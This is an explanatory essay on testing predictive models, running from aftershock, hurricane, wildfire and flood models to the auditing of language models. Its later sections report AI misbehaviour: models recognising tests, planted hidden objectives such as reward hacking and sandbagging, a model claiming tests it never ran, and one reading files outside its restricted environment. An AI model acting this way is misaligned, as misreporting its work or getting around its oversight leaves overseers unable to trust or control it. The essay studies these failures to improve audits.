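Aftershocks are common enough to test predictions properly, but a good score was still misleading. In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a deep network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. According to Scientific American, they divided the surrounding area into cells 5 km across and gave the network data on how the earthquake had changed the stress in each. The network had six hidden layers and 13,451 adjustable parameters. It reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Coulomb stress, a standard physical measure of whether a stress change brings faults closer to slipping.

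Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, also got an AUC of 0.85, using logistic regression with two adjustable numbers. Its only input was a single measure of stress, such as the sum of the absolute changes. They then replaced stress with two quantities that are easier to measure, the distance r from the rupture and the average slip d (how far the two sides of the fault moved past each other), both in metres:

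probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d)).

This version has three adjustable numbers and an AUC of 0.86. After an earthquake with one metre of slip, it gives a cell 10 km away a probability of 71% and a cell 100 km away 19%. Doubling the distance has the same effect as cutting the slip to a quarter, because the number for distance (2.32) is twice the number for slip (1.16). A seismologist can compare this pattern with existing knowledge, since seismologists have long described aftershocks as becoming less common farther from the rupture, as Mignan (2019) points out in *Forecasting aftershocks*. The stress figures, by contrast, depend on assumptions about the crust, such as that it is uniform.

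The network's score looked impressive partly because it was compared with a weak baseline. Some of the same researchers had already reported an AUC of about 0.85 for simple stress measures in 2017. The AUC also didn't show how often the predictions were wrong. When Mignan and Broccardo counted every cell with a probability above 50% as a predicted aftershock location, only 5.4% of those cells had an aftershock, for the network and the simple models alike. The 71% above is therefore useful for ranking but is not a real probability. A likely reason is that the training data contained equal numbers of cells with and without aftershocks, while the real numbers are far from equal.

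DeVries and colleagues had examined what the network learned. According to the abstract in Harvard FAS Research Computing's *Deep learning of aftershock patterns*, each of three simple stress measures explained more than 98% of the variation in its predictions. They presented this as an insight from machine learning, but it also strongly suggested that the network was unnecessary. A better baseline would have shown this without any interpretation. The simple formula also lets people see what drives the forecast and recalculate it soon after an earthquake.

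The case fits Rudin's claim about tables of meaningful data, since the network had only 12 inputs per cell. The cells, about 131,000 in all, also came from just 199 earthquakes, so they provided much less evidence than that many independent observations would.

Later earthquake research has had similar trouble with baselines. The standard statistical model, ETAS, combines a steady background rate of earthquakes with the further earthquakes that each one triggers. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) tested five neural models against ETAS, and none did better. An earlier benchmark left out ETAS and the region's largest earthquake sequence, and it leaked information into the training data by splitting earthquakes into training and test sets out of time order. *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) reports that purely neural models still don't consistently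 beat ETAS, and proposes building the known laws of earthquakes into the networks.

### How Florida reviews hurricane models

Hurricanes are too infrequent to test a loss model properly against outcomes, so Florida has experts examine the models themselves. In 1995 the state created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to judge the models that insurers use to justify their premiums. The Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025) require insurers to base the hurricane losses in their rate filings on methods the commission has found accurate or reliable, without adjusting those methods. The commission must revise its standards every odd-numbered year.

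The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) lists separate standards for a model's storms, building damage, insurance calculations and software. Dividing a model this way makes it easier to test. One hurricane produces a single statewide loss but many wind readings and thousands of insurance claims. Modellers can compare their simulated winds with the readings, and their damage estimates with claims for each type of building. These comparisons can also expose errors that cancel each other out in the total, as errors can in climate models.

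Other standards cover sensitivity (how much the output changes when an input does), uncertainty, and whether losses have a logical relationship to risk. The 2025 list also includes a standard on the use of artificial intelligence. A reviewer might check that a stronger roof never raises the predicted damage. Reviewers can use checks like these to reject a bad model without waiting for another hurricane, but they can't use them to establish how often the strongest storms will strike. Estimates of that frequency depend on a short record and on assumptions about the climate.

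The review is more open to experts than to the public. The law keeps companies' trade secrets out of public records and lets the commission discuss them in closed meetings, which it must record in full. A team of specialists visits the modellers. In May 2025 it spent three days at Florida International University examining the state's public hurricane model, according to the commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025). Insurers may also use that model.

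A commercial model is therefore no longer secret from the reviewers, though it still is from homeowners. That is a reasonable compromise if the reviewers are competent and independent. But the commission's 2025 report lists five of its 12 seats as vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems. The visiting team did have specialists in all three fields.

### What owners learn about wildfire scores

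Insurers in fire-prone states often give each home a wildfire risk score. At public meetings in California, many people testified that they hadn't known these scores existed and had no right to appeal incorrect ones, according to United Policyholders' *State enforces nation's first wildfire safety regulation*.

The California Code of Regulations now requires an insurer that uses a wildfire risk score to set premiums to give the score to the policyholder or applicant in writing. PropertyCasualty360's *California's wildfire safety regulation for insurers* (2022) lists the deadlines: 15 days after a completed application, at least 45 days before a renewal and at least 75 days before a refusal to renew. The insurer must also explain how to appeal. If the owner has reduced the risk since the score was last calculated, the insurer must provide a revised score within 30 days of learning of the work.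 The California Department of Insurance's *FAQ Mitigation in Rating Plans and Wildfire Risk Models Regulation* adds that an insurer may have to change a score after an appeal.

Colorado's insurance regulator issued a bulletin on similar notices in April 2026. PropertyCasualty360's *Colorado written notices to policyholders regarding risk scores and mitigation discounts* (2026) reports that applicants and policyholders must be told the score, the insurer's range of scores, the available discounts and any right to appeal. The range is useful because an owner can't interpret a score of 72 without knowing where the scale ends.

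An appeal can correct a wrong fact, such as a record of a wooden roof on a house that has tiles, but it is much less useful for correcting the model. An owner can't show that a 1% yearly risk is too high by pointing out that the house hasn't burned in 30 years. Testing how the score relates to fires takes claims data from thousands of homes, which insurers and regulators have but owners don't. Consumer Watchdog (2022), a campaign group, therefore wanted California to make insurers publicly disclose the models they use to decide whom to cover. It also wanted owners to be able to appeal scores that insurers use to refuse or end coverage.

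Public disclosure would help outsiders investigate disagreements. But if one insurer scores a house 30 out of 100 and another scores it 80, the owner can't tell which is closer to the truth, even if both explain their scores accurately. Showing that the scores fit an accepted risk map wouldn't settle the matter either, because models that match such a map equally well can differ in how well they predict real fires. In *FireScope*, Markov, Ailuro and colleagues (2025) trained models to reproduce an American wildfire map that was itself produced by simulations. A small network that used only climate data and a language model that also used satellite images both agreed with the map at a weighted kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On real fires in Europe, the climate network had an AUC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, and the language model had 0.75.

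In *WildfireGenome*, Liu and Mostafavi (2025) found that risk models trained in one American county sometimes did worse than chance in another. These are research models, not commercial scores, but they show how two scores could look equally good where they were trained and conflict elsewhere. A regulator could measure how much commercial scores conflict by requiring every company to score the same few thousand houses, including some that later burned, using only information from before the fires.

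### Factors that predict loss and changes that reduce it

California's rules let owners lower their scores by reducing the risk, but changing a factor that predicts loss does not necessarily prevent the loss. Suppose a fire destroys 20% of homes with wooden roofs and 5% of homes with tile roofs, whether or not they have shrubs. If 800 of 1,000 homes with shrubs have wooden roofs and the rest have tile, the fire destroys 170 of them. If only 200 of 1,000 homes without shrubs have wooden roofs, it destroys 80.

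A model that records shrubs but not roofs would correctly predict about twice the loss for homes with shrubs as for homes without them. SHAP would faithfully attribute the higher score to the shrubs. Yet an owner who cleared them would gain no protection, while one who replaced a wooden roof would gain a lot. In real fires, clearing shrubs may well help, but the score can't establish that, however accurate it is.

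The California Department of Insurance allows insurers to use additional factors that are "substantially related to risk of wildfire loss". That relationship may be enough to set a price, but telling a homeowner to spend $20,000 on a change to their house requires evidence that the change works, such as fire tests on building materials or comparisons between similar homes with and without it.

Liu and Mostafavi found that predicted risk rose sharply once needleleaf forest covered about 30 to 40% of an area, and called this an actionable threshold for managing vegetation. But their risk labels combined seven federal indicators, such as the modelled probability of burning, rather than records of actual fires. The threshold therefore describes how their model reproduces those indicators. It may suggest where to study forest thinning, but it doesn't show that reducing needleleaf cover from 45%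 to 25% would lower the danger. Farajpoor and Narimani similarly note that vegetation near buildings can help identify homes at risk, but that this doesn't prove removing it would cut losses.

### Written reasons for fire and flood forecasts

Written reasons are easier to read than a list of attributions, and they seem to have improved FireScope's forecasts. The language model writes out its reasoning about an area, then assigns the area a risk level from 0 to 9, which a second network uses to draw a detailed map. On the European fires, the language model had an AUC of 0.75 when trained with written reasoning and 0.70 without it.

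Markov and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning was informative. They summarised it for 50 areas, removed the conclusions and asked two wildfire experts to infer the risk level. The experts' weighted kappas were 0.33 and 0.11, and with only 50 areas, the lower figure could easily be due to chance. The researchers also gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model, the correct answers and asked it to justify them. With that reasoning, the same experts reached 0.50 and 0.59.

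The experts learned more from reasons GPT-5 wrote to fit a known answer than from the reasoning behind an actual prediction, which is a reason to be wary of persuasive explanations. The test measures how much information a text carries about the risk level, not whether the text describes how a model reached it. To examine how the reasoning affects the prediction, the researchers rewrote FireScope's reasoning to argue for the opposite risk level, and the predicted risk moved about a third of the way towards it. The reasoning therefore influences the map, but much of the prediction stays the same when the reasoning changes.

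Flood authorities already give causal explanations for their forecasts, such as heavy rain on saturated soil, partly to make the forecasts more credible. *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman, 2026) presents a system that produces such explanations for a neural network that predicts river flow. The system describes each high flow with six patterns, such as delayed snowmelt, and combines them using weights suited to the river basin. Its median fidelity to the network's predictions was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always giving the average prediction.

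Because the researchers trained this system to match the network's output rather than river measurements, it could give a convincing explanation for a predicted flood that never comes. An official might still spot a false forecast if the explanation included snowmelt in a basin with no snow.

*From Black Box to Insight* (Vu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SHAP charts to help emergency planners understand wildfire predictions, but only for fires that the models predicted correctly. Planners would learn more from charts of missed fires and false alarms, because they need to recognise when a forecast is likely to be wrong.

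### What different users need

In *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026) asked 30 residents of Los Angeles County about a proposed phone app that would estimate a home's wildfire risk from photographs. The app existed only as sketches. None of the 30 lived in Altadena or Pacific Palisades, where the January 2025 fires did some of their worst damage, so the study is better evidence of which questions residents might ask than of how common those questions would be.

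One sketch showed a score of 72 out of 100, plus or minus 10, labelled "high risk". Participants asked what that really meant, and wanted the app to mark which parts of a photograph raised the score. In the sketches, the uncertainty came from things like lighting and camera angle. But a score could be the same in every photograph of a home and still predict fire poorly. Residents would also need to know how often homes with that score burn, which the designers couldn't yet tell them because they hadn't built a model.

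The main obstacles to acting on the score were cost and property restrictions, which understanding the score would not have removed. Of the 29 people who answered a question about barriers, 19 chose cost and 11 chose restrictions on their property, while only one doubted that the recommended steps would reduce the risk. Privacy was the most common worry about the app itself, chosen by 18 of 28. One participant feared that the developers would sell the information to insurance companies.

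Other users have different decisions to make, so they need different information:

| User | Decision | Most useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Modeller | What to repair or replace | Errors in each part of the model, and results against strong baselines on events it has not seen |
| Regulator | Whether insurers may rely on the model | Its assumptions and their effect on premiums, past losses, and rival models' estimates |
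| Emergency manager | Whether and when to warn people | Calibrated probabilities, with the rates of missed events and false alarms at each lead time |
| Resident | Whether to appeal, and what to change at home | The facts recorded about the home, the meaning of the score, and affordable measures that work |

Researchers don't yet supply much of what emergency managers need. In Farajpoor and Narimani's review, 27 of the 137 studies (19.7%) used an explanation method, but only 16 used any method for expressing uncertainty, and two explicitly reported calibrated probabilities. The reviewers counted explanation methods whether or not anyone had checked their faithfulness. They also note that a flood map made after the peak and a warning issued beforehand can both be accurate, but only the warning gives people time to leave.

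Disclosed assumptions are more useful than an explanation when a decision depends on something the model holds fixed. Suppose a flood model puts a street's yearly risk at 1% and assumes a levee will hold. A feature attribution might trace this estimate to the street's low elevation and distance from the river. It would leave out the levee, which holds in every run of the model and so can't account for any difference between predictions. An emergency manager who knows about the assumption can ask for a second map in which the levee fails and plan evacuation routes that stay dry in both.

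A range is also useful when it crosses a legal threshold. If reasonable assumptions about rainfall put the street's risk between 0.5% and 2%, and the council bans building where the risk is above 1%, the choice of assumption determines whether owners can build.

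## Are behavioural tests enough for general-purpose language models?

A wildfire model estimates one kind of danger, but people use the same language model to write software, discuss an illness and carry out tasks on a computer. Its developers can't list every use in advance, so its goal is even less fully specified than a lender's or a hospital's.

Behavioural tests examine only a model's outputs, and developers can run thousands of them and still miss a rare fault. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 20,000 conversations. A developer who tried 4,000 conversations would have about an 82% chance (0.99995⁴⁰⁰⁰) of never seeing it. In a service that handles ten million conversations a day, it would happen about 500 times daily. Tests aimed at risky situations are more likely to find the fault, but only if someone thinks of a situation in which it occurs.

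### When a model recognises a test

A language model may pick up cues that a conversation is a test and respond differently, whereas a weather model runs the same way whether or not anyone is scoring it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can distort results in either direction. A model might behave well because it recognises the test, or badly because it treats a simulation as having no real consequences.

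Researchers disagree about how much it matters if a model can recognise a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the models carry some information about the difference, but not that the information affects their behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models whose output stated that they were being tested behaved much the same anyway. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

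More tests of the same kind can't resolve this, because a model that recognises one of them may recognise the rest.

### Amodei's case for looking inside

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that developers need to see inside their models. A language model's rules come from training rather than from a programmer, and training might also produce a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Behaviour is poor evidence about deception, since a deceptive model would try to look honest. Amodei compares relying on behaviour to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them.

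The aim is a scan, like an MRI, that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including some that no behavioural test had triggered. Developers would scan a model, retrain it to fix what they found, and scan it again. Amodei expected this to be possible within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting "most model problems" by 2027. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, of which Anthropic had found only a small fraction. He also thought it was too early for governments to require such scans, because nobody could yet say what the rules should be.

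This is a good argument that behaviour alone can't rule out deception. It doesn't follow that internal evidence can.

### Doubts about reliability

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise the whole research programme of explaining a network through its neurons and the circuits they form. They compare it to forecasting the weather by following every molecule. They argue that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, so any explanation short enough to read must leave out most of the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

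They also think the field has a poor record. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performed one task. They found a group of neurons that seemed to be involved, but these explained less of the model's behaviour when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. For example, the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

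The argument about length is strongest against using interpretability to certify that a model is safe, because that would require explaining the unusual cases too. It is weaker against using interpretability to find a particular fault, which doesn't require explaining the whole model. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour a way of looking inside models called representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons at once.

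Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at DeepMind, once accepted an argument like Amodei's. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) objects that this argument applies a strict standard to behavioural tests but not to interpretability, whose tools also have serious errors. For example, the autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained left part of Claude's activity undescribed, so a scan of the rest can't rule out deception in that part. Nanda doubts that either approach will make people highly confident about systems much more intelligent than humans, but admits that this forecast about future research could be wrong.

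Nanda proposes using interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Other layers might include having a second model read the first one's written reasoning, or questioning many copies of a model and looking for inconsistencies. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that by December 2025 the DeepMind team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to work it could test on concrete safety tasks.

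Adding interpretability tools to behavioural tests helps catch more faulty models only if the tools find faults that the tests miss. Suppose the tests miss 20% of faulty models and the tools miss 50%. If the misses are independent, only 10% of faulty models get past both. If the tools catch only models that the tests already catch, the figure stays at 20%. Adding checks also produces more false alarms. If the tests wrongly flag 10% of sound models and the tools independently flag 20%, then 28% of sound models will fail at least one check.

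### The hidden-objective audit

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported a blind audit of a language model that they had given a hidden objective. They trained it to exploit flaws in the process that graded its answers, known as reward hacking, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

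Amodei writes that some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability tools. But we can't tell from the audit how much those tools contributed, because every team that had the weights also had the training data, and a team that searches the data may find what the model learned without using those tools. Also, only one of the four teams lacked this access, and it was the one that failed. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance of it being that team.

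In a July 2025 follow-up, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers gave the same model to AI auditors that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single auditor found the objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many auditors raised this to 42%. The researchers concluded that interpretability and data search were both key to finding the objective. They had developed the auditors on the same model, so the rates may be lower on models that weren't used in development. Interpretability contributed to the original result, but neither study shows that it would have been enough without the training data.

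### Audits with and without internal tools

The best controlled comparison so far is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, Meta's open-weight language model. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained it not to disclose the behaviour. An AI auditor investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

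With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best behavioural tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Internal tools had mixed results:

| Type of target model | Effect of adding internal tools, on average |
|---|---|
| Trained on documents describing the behaviour, with weaker training against confessing | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
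| Trained on example conversations, with weaker training against confessing | Almost no change, at about 34% |
| Either kind, with stronger training against confessing | Success fell by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points |

One internal tool lowered the auditor's success rate to 22.3%. It altered the model's activity to make the model more honest, but the altered model often reported faults it didn't have, so the auditor followed false leads.

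Internal tools found some faults that conversation missed. One group of models argued against AI regulation only when specific laws came up. For one of these models, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with conversation alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance. The auditor succeeded in 14 attempts with a tool that describes internal activity in words, but in 15 with each of two behavioural tools. Another group of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped with these. With a behavioural tool that had the model write users' messages, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 on another, because many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic.

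The comparison favoured behavioural tools that called a second model. Each auditor could write the same amount of text, but the limit excluded the tools' own output, so these tools received extra computing. The success rates also don't measure false alarms, because every target had a planted fault and an auditor with nine wrong guesses still succeeded if its tenth was right. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and it sometimes failed to use good evidence. When a sparse autoencoder pointed to programming contests, for example, the auditor asked general coding questions and missed that the model was faking its solutions. A better auditor might gain more from the same tools.

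The UK AI Security Institute did include sound models in an earlier blind audit, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team trained five models, two of which hid some of their ability during tests. The other three were sound but had harmless oddities. A second team classified only one of the five correctly at first, and wrongly flagged all three sound models. Classifiers based on internal activity did better than behavioural methods but also raised false alarms. Once the auditors could train the models further, they classified two of the five correctly. This training was their most effective method, and it requires access to the weights but no understanding of them. One team and five models are too few to estimate how often any method works, but the result shows that an audit can mislead if it counts the faults it finds and ignores false alarms.

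Another difficulty is that a tool's value depends on how researchers plant the fault. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained models to give biased answers to medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients or more aggressive treatment for young ones. An AI auditor examined 163 of them. All three internal tools helped it identify racial bias, but one made it worse at identifying age bias. The auditor did well without internal tools when a model's written reasoning mentioned the patient's race, sex or age. Some biased models mentioned these far more often than others.

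Wang and colleagues also found that training that damaged a model's other abilities changed how visible its bias was. An internal tool detected more of the racial bias in models that kept more medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that still conversed well. A result from one set of planted faults may therefore not carry over to another, or to faults that arise in ordinary training.

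### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers publish system cards, which report how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's researchers used a tool that turns the model's internal activity into sentences. They applied it mostly to conversations that behavioural monitoring had already flagged from an early version of the model.

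In one conversation, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version "wins decisively" in testing. The tool's descriptions of the model's activity at that point included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". A careful reader could also have realised that no test had been run, because the model could not run code.

A second case would have been much harder to detect from the model's behaviour alone. The model spent months of simulated time talking with a user who had become dependent on it, and it handled the conversation well. Nobody mentioned grading, but the tool repeatedly described the model's internal activity as a response to a graded exercise. If that reading is correct, the good behaviour is weaker evidence of how the model would treat a real person. However, the tool's descriptions can be wrong, and this one has no outside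 confirmation like the missing code tools in the first case.

Secondary accounts of earlier cards describe similar findings. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in coding tasks where cheating the grader was a high risk, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden signs that the model was treating the task as graded. These signs almost never appeared in its written reasoning. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. This result is perhaps the most useful kind of internal evidence, because it suggests ordinary test scores were too favourable. Anthropic had not fully resolved the question when it released the model.

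None of these findings stopped a release. Anthropic concluded that the patterns in its September card did not indicate significant misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue aims its developers did not intend. Separately, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Outside evaluators caught those incidents, which Anthropic's own assessments had missed. An outside partner also caught the new model reading files outside its restricted environment, then found that an earlier model had used the same weakness. In these cards, internal evidence mostly helped to interpret behaviour, while observing models in new settings revealed the faults that changed the rating. These examples all come from one company with a strong commitment to interpretability, so other developers may use internal evidence differently.

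### A trial that could settle the question

Researchers could separate the value of interpretability from that of training data by comparing four groups of auditors, given interpretability tools only, training data only, both, or neither. Every group would need the same working time and the same computing budget, including the compute its tools use. Auditors with data but no interpretability tools should still get the best behavioural methods, so that interpretability isn't compared with a weak baseline.

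About half the models should be sound, some with harmless oddities, and the auditors shouldn't know how many are faulty. Researchers should plant the faults in several ways and report misses and false alarms separately. They would also need many models, because if one group found 60 of 100 faults and another found 70, the difference could easily be due to chance. Human teams can't audit a model again once they know the answer, so AI auditors would have to do most of the repetitions, with fewer human audits to check that the results agree.

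If interpretability tools found more faults with the same effort and no more false alarms, developers would have good reason to require an audit of a model's internals before release. If access to the training data alone produced the same gain, outside auditors should ask for the data first.

Planted faults may still differ from natural ones, but developers can also learn from real failures. Before release, they could save a model's internal readouts and the auditors' predictions of where it would misbehave. If someone later found a serious fault, the developers could check whether the auditors had predicted it, and how many of the other problems they predicted had not been seen.
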